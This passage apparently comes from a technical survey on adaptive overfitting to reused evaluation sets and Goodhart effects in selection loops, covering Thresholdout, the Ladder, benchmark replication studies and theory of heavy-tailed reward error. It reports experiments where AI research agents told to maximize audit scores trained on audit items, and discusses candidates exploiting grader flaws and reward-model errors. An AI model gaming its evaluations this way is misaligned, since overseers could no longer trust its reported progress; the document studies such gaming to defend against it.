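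The analyst computed each attribute's correlation with the label, first in the training data and then in the holdout. An attribute passed if the two correlations had the same sign and both were at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then built a classifier from the k passing attributes with the strongest training correlations, letting each vote on the label with the sign of its correlation, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the same holdout.

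With 500 attributes, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training data and the holdout, but 50% on fresh data. These figures are averages over 100 runs, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point.

About 500 of the 10,000 useless attributes pass the check by chance. Their holdout correlations average about 1.5 standard deviations, because the analyst has dropped all those below 1. Each correlation is only about 0.015, but a vote of 500 such attributes is right about 63% of the time on the holdout. The check that was meant to protect against overfitting to the training data therefore caused overfitting to the holdout. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which averages over several ways of dividing the data, would not solve the problem, because the same data would still be used both to select the attributes and to test the result.

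### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can learn about the holdout only through the algorithm's answers. The developer sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each candidate, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
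2. If the two differ by less than T plus a random amount, it returns the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout accuracy plus random noise and reduces B by 1.
4. Once B reaches 0, it stops answering.

In the second step, the analyst learns only that the two accuracies roughly agree. The analyst learns more about the holdout only when a candidate has overfitted the training data, and the noise limits how much.

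The proof relies on differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal records in databases. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only such outputs learns almost nothing about individual holdout items and so cannot fit a candidate to them. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, gives a bound for any procedure that chooses a candidate and satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The probability that the candidate's accuracy on a holdout of n items is off by more than ε is at most 6 exp(−ε²n), which is not much worse than the bound for a single candidate fixed in advance.

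Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the candidate's true accuracy, as long as the analyst has overfitted the training data fewer than B times. The number of candidates can be exponential in n, the number of holdout items, as long as fewer than roughly n² candidates are overfitted. The required number of holdout items grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with B (approximately √B in a second version of the bound).

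Thresholdout has considerable drawbacks. The developer needs training tasks that resemble the holdout tasks, and the answers are less precise. An analyst who often overfits will use up the budget and need new data. The settings in the proof also require enormous holdouts, and Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend those settings for direct use. In the random-label experiment, they used a threshold of 4 points and weaker noise than the proof requires. Thresholdout's reported accuracy was then off by up to 4 points, but the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout. In a second version, 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried real information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

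### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the organizer mainly needs a reliable figure for the best entry so far. Restated for accuracy, the algorithm keeps one released score and a step size η:

1. It scores the new candidate on the audit.
2. If the score exceeds the released score by more than η, it releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, it shows the old released score again.

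A participant therefore learns only that a failed candidate failed. To build the majority vote above, a participant needs to know which random classifiers scored slightly better than half, and the Ladder stops reporting this after the first few submissions.

The proof counts the possible histories of released scores. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the released score can rise by η only about 1/η times. A list of the rounds in which the score rose, with the new values, records everything the participant has learned in k rounds. There are at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) such lists. If the participant's strategy is fixed, each list determines the next candidate, so the set of possible candidates exists before anyone draws the audit. The Hoeffding calculation then applies to that set. The logarithm of its size is roughly ln(k)/η, so the error is about √(ln(k)/(ηn)), plus η for the step. The two terms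 are equal when η is about (ln(k)/n)^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt prove that the released score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true performance so far. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting idea to self-improving agents.

Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for candidates fixed in advance. No method can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than √(log(k)/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improves the Ladder's rate to about n^(−2/5) and shows that any further improvement would also solve a more general problem on which researchers had made little progress. If one participant holds several accounts, each with its own Ladder, the number of items needed to keep the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward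 a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). Parallel searches that share their findings would have the same effect.

The step size η is hard to choose because the leaderboard misses real improvements if it is too large and registers noise if it is too small. Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder instead requires the new score to beat the old one by one standard error of the paired difference. They tested it against the majority-vote attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard. Ordinary scoring, rounded to five decimal places, soon showed a large false gain. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from the best of k random entries, even after they adapted the attack to target it. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as ordinary scoring.

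The formulas make it possible to compare how many items each method needs for a guarantee of being within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence:

| Method | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates fixed in advance, one shared audit | 415 | 645 |
| Adaptive candidates, a fresh audit for each | 41,500 | 6.4 million |
| Adaptive candidates, Ladder with a step of 3.5 points | 34,000 | 51,000 |
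| Adaptive candidates, Thresholdout with a budget of 10 | 14 million | 21 million |

The Ladder's figure covers only the best score so far, while the other rows cover every answer. With 100 candidates, the Ladder needs almost as many items as using a fresh audit each time, but with 10,000 it needs less than a hundredth as many. An audit of a few hundred items is far smaller than any of the adaptive figures. However, these figures are for worst-case guarantees, which hold against every possible strategy, and both remedies worked in simulations with far fewer items.

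### A bound that does not depend on the number of rounds

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta prove a different kind of limit. If the audit's error is at most D for every model the loop could reach, the total gain measured on the audit exceeds the true gain by at most 2D, however many rounds the loop runs.

The proof is short. Let a(t) be the audit score after round t and p(t) the true performance. The gain in each round is the new score minus the previous one, and it counts as negative if the score falls. When the gains over T rounds are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

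[a(1) − a(0)] + [a(2) − a(1)] + … + [a(T) − a(T−1)] = a(T) − a(0)

By assumption, a(T) is at most p(T) + D, and a(0) is at least p(0) − D. Therefore

total audit gain ≤ p(T) − p(0) + 2D

If every model is scored on the same audit, the intermediate scores cancel when the gains are added, so only the first and last models affect the total measured gain. The earlier loop with harmful candidates drew new items each round, so each incumbent had one score when it was selected and another when it was compared with the next candidate. These two scores did not cancel, so the loop could record steady gains while the model got worse.

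The loop must also count declines as negative gains. If it counts only improvements, a model that alternates between a good and a bad state gets credit for each recovery. In Mittal and Gupta's test of this, the positive changes totaled 1.42, while the actual change from start to finish was −0.07.

If the loop can reach N different models, the Hoeffding calculation gives D = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) for accuracy. N counts every model the loop could have reached under any feedback, which may be far more than it tested. With 1,000 items, δ = 0.05 and 100 possible models, D is 6.4 points and the limit on false gain is 13 points. If the proposer can write any 20-word instruction from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, N is 10⁸⁰, D is 31 points and the limit is 61 points. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula, but the loop's freedom to adapt still affects the limit through N.

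The limit becomes useless once a model can memorize the audit. A class of models that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on n items has at least 2ⁿ members, so the formula gives a D of at least 59 points for any n. Such a class includes a model that answers every audit item correctly and performs badly on everything else. In the 24-item case mentioned earlier, the model was trained directly on the audit items, and its audit score rose while its real performance fell. The theorem still holds in that case because D is large enough to allow the gap.

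Mittal and Gupta also tested whether scores alone can leak enough information to produce a false gain, measured as progress on the reused audit minus progress on fresh data. An attacking program made 8,000 queries to a 200-item audit, seeing only the score of each model it proposed and never the items. The false gain reached 3.24, and in all 20 runs it exceeded 1.64, the limit the formula gives for 8,000 models fixed in advance. These figures are in units of log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions and which they capped at about 4.6. The experiment shows how far the false gain can exceed that limit when models are chosen using earlier scores.

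The false gain fell as the audit grew. It exceeded the limit in every run with up to 800 items and in none with 3,200 or more. At 200 items, scoring each query on a fresh random subset of the audit reduced the false gain to 1.37. The Ladder, rounded scores and a single release of the score each reduced it to zero. Rounding must be coarse to have this effect, because the majority-vote attack works whenever scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, or 7 points for 200 items. A false gain of zero doesn't show that an honest search would still make progress with so little feedback.

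### What the worst case requires

The constructions in this section give the attacker advantages that a selection loop may not have, such as questions with only two possible answers. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m possible answers, an attacker needs at least about m times as many queries to reach the same false gain, as long as the number of queries is small compared with n/m. They also attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from the predictions of a model with about 75% accuracy. Their best attack concentrated on the classes that the model rated most likely for each image, and it overfitted by about 3% after 5,000 queries. The majority vote of coin tossers would gain about 7 points from 5,000 queries on 50,000 yes-or-no questions.

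A proposer also has an advantage if it can control each answer separately. It has little of this control if it can change only a one-sentence instruction, and more if it writes programs or long prompts. If it also sees the audit items, it can store their answers in the program or prompt. Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-intentioned practitioner would carry out their stronger attacks by accident, because the attacks take some sophistication. But the random-label experiment required only that a developer select on the holdout and then report the score from it.

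Overfitting to the audit also depends on how much the loop reveals to the proposer. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because analysts look only for submissions that clearly beat their previous best, which amounts to running the Ladder algorithm by hand. A loop comes close to this if the proposer learns only whether a candidate won by a clear margin, but it loses this protection if the proposer also sees rejected candidates' scores or the audit items they failed.

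## The case that reuse does little harm in practice

For about a decade, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same few test sets, the kind of reuse that can do serious harm in worst-case theory. When a group at Berkeley collected new test images, the classifiers' scores fell but their ranking hardly changed. The argument is that the theory is correct but describes strategies that developers rarely follow, so a large audit can stay reliable under far more reuse than the theory guarantees. The evidence comes mostly from image benchmarks and prediction competitions, and more recently from experiments with AI research agents.

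### New test sets for old benchmarks

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions as closely as they could. They then tested a wide range of published models on the 10,000 new images for ImageNet and the 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

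Every model they report did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Five of the CIFAR-10 models show the pattern:

| Original rank | New rank | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 14 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 24 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
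| 30 | 30 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| 31 | 31 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

A model may score lower on a new test set because the new sample is unlucky, because the model overfitted the old test items, or because the new images are harder. Recht and colleagues rule out luck as the main cause, because sampling noise on 10,000 images is at most about 1 point either way. If overfitting were the cause, later models should lose more than earlier ones, since their developers had more old results to learn from. Instead, later models lost less. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had already found smaller drops for newer models.

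That leaves harder images. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but vary as much as the old ones, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. The last column of the table gives that fall, calculated from the published accuracies. It is nearly constant, although the drop in points varies by a factor of four. A uniformly harder test therefore explains both the lower scores and the slope of 1.7. The slope doesn't show that newer models are better protected against overfitting, because a classifier near 100% simply has less room to fall.

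A further experiment confirmed that scores are sensitive to the choice of images. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, varying only how many crowd workers had to agree that a photograph showed its class. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the version with the most similar worker agreement, 3 points lower on a stricter version, and 2 points higher on the strictest.

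### A uniform drop and a wrong order

If accuracy drops uniformly on a new test set, the old scores were too high but still ranked the models correctly, so the error is harmless in a selection loop. A developer who chose the best CIFAR-10 model on the old test set would have expected 98.4% accuracy and got 95.5%, but would still have chosen the best model.

The replications support this only for models that differ by more than a point or so. In the ImageNet ranking, the model in first place with 82.9% dropped to third on the new images, and the model in fourth place with 82.5% rose to first. Choosing the original leader would have made no noticeable difference to accuracy, as both scored 72.2% on the new test. But a selection loop typically compares models this close, so a high correlation across a decade of models is weak evidence that the loop chooses the better one.

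Recht and colleagues also point out that they can't exclude every kind of overfitting. If reuse had inflated all the scores by about the same amount, their order would not change and the drop would look like a difference in difficulty between the test sets. Ruling this out requires a second test set drawn from exactly the same source as the first.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, routinely produces such pairs of test sets, usually by splitting one test set at random. Participants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on the public part throughout the competition. Their scores on the private part decide the winners and stay hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

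They found little overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one of these, the organizers had not split the data at random. Three others had very small test sets, and the fifth had a test set of about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The competition with the most submissions, more than 35,000, had about 249,000 public test items, and even its top tenth of submissions scored about the same on the public and private test sets.

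Roelofs and colleagues did find small effects when they looked more closely. For each submission, they calculated how large a gap a random split would produce. In most of the competitions they examined in detail, large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts. This pattern is consistent with mild overfitting to the public scores, although chance in a single split also affects similar submissions in similar ways. In one competition, the top submissions' public scores were about 1 point too high. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with nearly 60,000 public items, sampling noise in a single score is only about 0.2 points.

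Roelofs and colleagues left out changes in rank because noise alone can reorder hundreds of teams with nearly equal scores, so a reshuffled ranking does not prove adaptive overfitting. This is reasonable for their question, but misordering harms a selection loop whatever the cause. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a more recent study of the platform, likewise found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, with considerable variance.

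### Similar models make similar mistakes

Real models tend to err on the same examples, unlike the random classifiers in the majority-vote attack, whose errors are independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors.

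Agreement between models makes paired comparisons more precise. If two models with similar accuracy agree on 85% of 50,000 images, they differ on 15%, and the standard error of their measured accuracy difference is √(0.15/50,000), or 0.17 percentage points. If their errors were independent and both had the average accuracy of about 76%, it would be 0.27 points.

Agreement between models also limits how far the luckiest of them can score above its true accuracy, because similar models offer fewer independent chances of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models a researcher can test on ImageNet's 50,000 images while keeping every score within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy with 95% probability. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance, and accounting for the observed agreement allows about four times as many. If some images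 are easy for every model and the models err independently on the rest, the number rises to 100 million. Real models don't quite fit this assumption, but Mania and colleagues expect the departures to make overfitting even less likely.

Those numbers don't carry over directly to adaptive search. A researcher who sees exact scores on 50,000 images can get 50,001 different results for the first model and about 2.5 billion combinations for the first two. Each combination could lead to a different third model, so there are already more than 100 million possible models. Mania and colleagues prove a better adaptive bound, in which the error grows like √(√k/n) instead of √(k/n) for k models, but it requires that every model the researcher might have built, under any feedback, resembles one from a sufficiently small collection. They found encouraging evidence of similarity in an automated search that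 adapts network designs to earlier results. Twenty randomly chosen designs from that search agreed on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images. However, this evidence covers only designs the search visited, and the proof also requires similarity among those it would have visited after other scores.

Similarity between candidates helps a loop less when its audit is small. Two candidates that agree on 97.5% of items can differ in accuracy by at most 2.5 points, so luck is unlikely to put one score far above the other. But an audit of 100 items will contain only two or three on which they differ, and the loop chooses between the candidates on those items alone, which makes small real gains hard to find.

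### What developers look for

Another explanation is that ordinary developers choose among familiar network designs and training settings rather than searching for quirks of the audit. They train on separate data and usually abandon anything that doesn't fit that data well. Recht and colleagues suggest that this leaves few models to choose from, even though a neural network has an enormous number of possible settings. They also consider the earlier suggestion that researchers in effect run the Ladder by hand, but say their experiments give little reason to prefer either explanation.

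Some developers do search for quirks in the held-out data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. By its own account, the team had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its performance curve peaked sharply on the public data but not on the private data.

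A selection loop automates what that team did by hand. Kaggle also restrains its participants in ways that a loop may not. According to Blum and Hardt, it limits how often they may submit and, to some extent, the precision of the scores they see. Because the private score decides the prize, a participant gains nothing by overfitting the public score. A loop that rewards its proposer only for audit gains provides no such incentive against overfitting the audit.

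### Why short descriptions cannot overfit much

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers a more general explanation and tests it on AI agents. A researcher may look at hundreds of audit scores, but the method they end up with is often a short list of standard choices, such as a network type, an optimizer and a batch size. The paper builds on a proposal by Arora and Zhang, who measure how long a message an expert would need in order to rebuild the model. The expert knows the field but has learned nothing from the benchmark, so if a short message is enough, the model can contain only a little information about the audit.

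The bound follows from counting messages. Fix a code of b-bit messages and a reader who turns each message into a model, both before anyone draws the audit. The reader may use the training data but never sees the audit. There are 2ᵇ possible messages and so at most 2ᵇ possible models, and none of these models depends on the audit. The earlier Hoeffding bound for k candidates fixed in advance therefore applies with k = 2ᵇ, which gives

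ε = √( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

For 200 bits, 10,000 items and 95% confidence, b ln 2 is 138.6 and ln(2/0.05) is 3.7. The error is then at most √(142.3/20,000), or 8.4 percentage points. The bound holds for all the messages at once, so it applies however many scores the researcher looked at before choosing one.

The earlier limit on total false gain depended on how many models the loop could have reached. Here, it depends only on how many models a short message can describe, provided that the model a reader builds from the message performs as well as the original.

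The bound depends heavily on the size of the audit. With 95% confidence, the largest possible error in points is:

| Audit items | Model fixed in advance | 20 bits | 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 30 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

### Experiments with research agents

Bertran and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus, in three roles. An explorer changed a training program for up to several hundred rounds and received each new model's score on a reused audit. A compressor summarized the method from the explorer's records in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A reproducer received only this prompt, the training data and starter code, and tried to build an equally good model. The eight tasks included classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a small language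 model. The audits had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, or 5 million tokens for the language-modeling task.

On all eight tasks, the explorer's audit scores stayed close to its scores on separate data that it never saw. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of the 41 points where it had set a new best score. For the language-modeling task, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices, yet the reproducers' performance held up with 16-token prompts and fell sharply only at 8 tokens. With an empty prompt, the reproducers reached only the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

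"Matched" here means within a relative 5% of the explorer's result. A reproducer with 89.5% accuracy would match an explorer with 94%, so this measure could miss overfitting of several points. The formal guarantee is also loose, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to 16.6 bits, so 200 bits is about twelve tokens, and for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 items the bound is about 20 points. The guarantee also covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The small gaps on unseen data are therefore stronger evidence than the bound.

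In a second experiment, the explorer received only one bit of feedback per model, indicating whether that model had beaten the best so far, instead of a score. It did as well as before or slightly better on all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues infer that the agents were choosing among methods whose differences were large enough to detect with a yes-or-no answer.

This version does give a guarantee for the explorer's own models. With at most 50 models and 7 improvements, counting the first model as an improvement, the explorer learns only which rounds brought improvements. The other six improvements can be placed among the remaining 49 rounds in about 14 million ways, or 24 bits. With 5,000 items, the error is at most 4.7 points at the last improvement. A sharper calculation for high accuracies lowers the limits to 0.6 to 2.5 points across five classification tasks, where the observed gaps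 were 0 to 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the theory fail. They told explorers to maximize the audit score by any means, gave them the audit items, and on several tasks used smaller audits or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the audit result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on audit items. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result was a good warning sign for open cheating. The test is less informative about a loop that has no access to the items and overfits by a few points through selection alone.

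### Large audits and small ones

The cases where reuse appears to do little harm all involve large audits. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, the most popular Kaggle competitions had thousands to hundreds of thousands of public items, and the research agents had at least 5,000 in the ordinary experiments. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, and most of their outliers had small test sets. Many agent loops use far fewer items. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), for example, used 24 tasks to select prompts.

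The guarantees are too weak to be useful for audits this small. With the same 50 models and 7 improvements, the one-bit procedure above would allow an error of 33 points with 100 items and 68 points with 24. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the original Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the sample is small. A loop with a small audit may still choose good changes, but neither the bounds nor the benchmark studies give a reason to expect that.

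The bound is also looser for candidates that take more bits to describe. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, a short message was enough to describe a candidate because the training data supplied the rest of the information. A loop that edits prompts may produce a 500-token prompt, which takes about 8,300 bits to describe. The bound is then 54 points, even with 10,000 items. A developer could apply their idea by having a fresh model with no access to the audit rewrite the winning prompt in a sentence or two, then checking whether the gain survives. If it does, the shorter prompt has a much tighter bound.

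Even with thousands of audit items, some accepted changes don't help. Sun and colleagues ran self-improvement loops for 200 rounds on a reused audit of 2,000 or 10,000 items, and up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted were not real improvements. Bertran and colleagues mention a large reanalysis of hyperparameter searches, in which Schneider, Bischl and Feurer found that overfitting to the validation score was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough to select settings worse than the defaults. So reuse can do little harm on average and still leave a particular search with a worse system than it started with.

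### Language models and leaked test items

The image replications don't show whether benchmarks for language models withstand reuse as well. Recht and colleagues named language tasks as a natural next step. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes one check on a text-search benchmark. The leading entry on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on 45 private ones, depending on the measure. With so few private queries, noise could easily explain the difference.

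Leaked items can also distort fresh tests of language models. A model may have been trained on benchmark questions and answers, which can raise its score even if the benchmark was never used for selection. The description-length bound doesn't cover this case, because a reader that has memorized the audit is no longer independent of it. Bertran and colleagues consider leakage unlikely to explain their results, since the explorer needed many rounds to improve and the reproducers did badly with very short prompts. They also banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet. They concede that none of this rules out leakage, and they recommend using data collected after the model's training ended.

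A system may score lower on fresh items because of leakage, overfitting by selection or harder questions. To help separate these causes, a developer can score both the starting system and the final one on the old and the fresh items. Selection cannot have caused any gap that the starting system already shows, so that gap comes from leakage, difficulty or chance. If the gap grows during the loop by more than noise would explain, selection is the likely cause, though a new prompt might also help the model recall leaked answers. Leakage that helps all of a loop's candidates equally doesn't change their order, but leakage can easily change the order of models from different companies, because one may have seen the questions and another not.

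## The case that the measure, not the noise, is the problem

A large audit protects against sampling noise but not against audit bias, which comes from the choice of tasks or from the grader. On this view, audit bias is the main danger because a search through many candidates will eventually find some that the audit overrates. A larger audit only makes those candidates more likely to rank first. The theory behind this view comes mostly from research on AI systems that learn from imperfect rewards, where the same problem appears on a larger scale.

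### A flaw that few candidates exploit

Suppose the grader of a coding audit has a flaw that gives some wrong programs full marks, and 1% of candidates exploit it, whether or not anyone intended this. The probability that at least one of K candidates exploits the flaw is 1 − 0.99ᴷ, regardless of how many items the audit has. That is 4% for 4 candidates and 95% for 300.

To see what this does to selection, assume an audit so large that it has no sampling noise. The candidates' true performance has a standard deviation of 2 points, and exploiting the flaw adds 10 points to a candidate's score but nothing to its true performance. The winner's average lead over the average candidate is then, in points:

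| Candidates | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 22% | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| 300 | 95% | 11.2 | 1.7 |

With sampling noise alone, testing more candidates at the same noise level always raised the true lead. Here the true lead peaks at around 25 candidates and then falls, because the winner is increasingly likely to be one of the few that exploit the flaw. If exploiting it also lowered true performance by 5 points while still adding 10 to the score, the winner among 300 candidates would on average be 3 points worse than a candidate picked at random.

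### Light and heavy tails

The flaw is harmful because it is rare but large compared with the real differences between candidates. The general theory describes this by the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly large errors become rare. An error X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws, where P(X > x) is proportional to 1/xᵏ, are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

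El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze a measure that equals the goal plus an error. They study what happens to the goal as a selector keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of candidates, choosing those that score highest on the measure. All but one of their theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad candidates are equally likely to get a lucky error of any given size.

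The table below applies their model to candidates whose true performance is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The error has a standard deviation of 10 in every column, and the power law is one whose density falls as 1/x^3.5. The entries are the average true performance of the candidates kept:

| Candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 | 50 |
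| Top 10% | 91 | 90 | 92 |
| Top 1% | 95 | 90 | 83 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 97 | 90 | 68 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 90 | 58 |

In all three columns, a developer who checked the audit on ordinary candidates would find a correlation of 0.94 between score and true performance. Mild selection would also work about equally well in each, and the columns differ only under strong selection.

With normal error, harder selection keeps helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove their theorem for this case by assuming that the goal is normal too. As selection gets harder, the correlation between goal and measure among the selected candidates approaches zero, but very slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the goal's, they estimate that the correlation remains substantial until the selector keeps fewer than about 1 in 270,000 candidates.

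If error is exponential and true performance is spread evenly over a fixed range, raising the required score stops helping once it exceeds the highest possible true performance. Every candidate then needs a positive error to reach it. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the amount by which a passing candidate exceeds the required score has the same distribution for good and bad candidates, so it gives no further information about which are better.

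With power-law error, the gains from selection eventually shrink as the required score rises. Suppose the required score is 200 in the example above. A candidate with a true performance of 100 needs an error of at least 100, while one with a true performance of 0 needs at least 200. The average size of a power-law error above some minimum is proportional to that minimum, so when the worse candidate passes, it exceeds the required score by more on average. The average passing score is about 333 for the worse candidate and 267 for the better one. Better candidates still pass more often, but among those that pass, a higher score indicates lower true performance. As selection tightens, average true performance falls back toward 50, but not below it, because independent errors don't favor worse candidates.

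The effect of selection depends on how the error's tail compares with the goal's. If both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the measure becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal among the highest-scoring candidates. If the error has the thicker tail, selection eventually does harm, but sometimes only when it is extreme. In one of their numerical examples, the harm began only when the selector kept about 1 candidate in 4 million.

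They also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, which is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. For a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be too strict. In the table's power-law column, the limit would be the top 35%, but selecting the top 10% gives better results.

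### When the error depends on quality

It is a strong assumption that audit bias is independent of true performance. A program that tricks its grader has often skipped the real work, so large errors may occur mainly among bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem drops the assumption and shows that true performance can then become infinitely bad as selection tightens. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true performance, but its tail is thicker for worse candidates, so extreme scores come mostly from very bad ones.

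Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is greater than b, the average goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With variances a = 4 and b = 1, each extra point of required score adds 0.8 points of true performance if the errors are independent, 0.71 if the covariance c is +1, and a full point if it is −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure approaches zero. This result depends on the condition on the variances. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the gain per point is −1/6, so candidates with higher scores are worse on average even though every distribution is normal.

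Their second case combines an exponentially distributed goal with a power-law error that tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. As selection tightens, the goal falls toward its minimum of 0. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the pattern for independent errors, so the error's tail alone doesn't determine how much harm selection does.

In another example of dependence, from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), true performance is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates between −1 and 1 are measured with a normal error of standard deviation 2, and all others are measured exactly. An exactly measured candidate scores 10 only if it is 10 standard deviations above average, a chance of about 1 in 10²³. A candidate at 1 can score 10 with an error of 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, which happens about once in 300,000 tries.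 Almost every very high score therefore belongs to a mediocre candidate. As the score rises, the average true performance of the candidates who reach it approaches 1, because those near 1 need the smallest errors, though the paper gives the limit as 0. With either limit, selecting for still higher scores eventually stops improving true performance, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero for every candidate.

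### Staying close to the starting system

A natural safeguard is to allow only small changes. Developers do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a neural network trained to predict human preferences. To limit the damage from its errors, developers penalize the language model for moving away from its starting behavior. They measure the distance by KL divergence, the sum of P log(P/Q) over all possible outputs, where P is an output's new probability and Q its old one.

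Kwa and colleagues prove that this safeguard can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that the starting model produces an answer with a reward above x is 1/x³, so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion tries. If training raises this to once in a thousand, the average reward increases by at least about 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. Using more extreme rewards in the same construction lowers the divergence toward zero without lowering the gain. If the chance of a reward above x were e^(−x) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 1, however extreme the rewards.

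This result doesn't require reward error and true performance to be independent. If true performance is light-tailed, a model that stays close to its starting point can't improve its true performance much, even if its average reward is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the model fails to improve and doesn't necessarily get worse.

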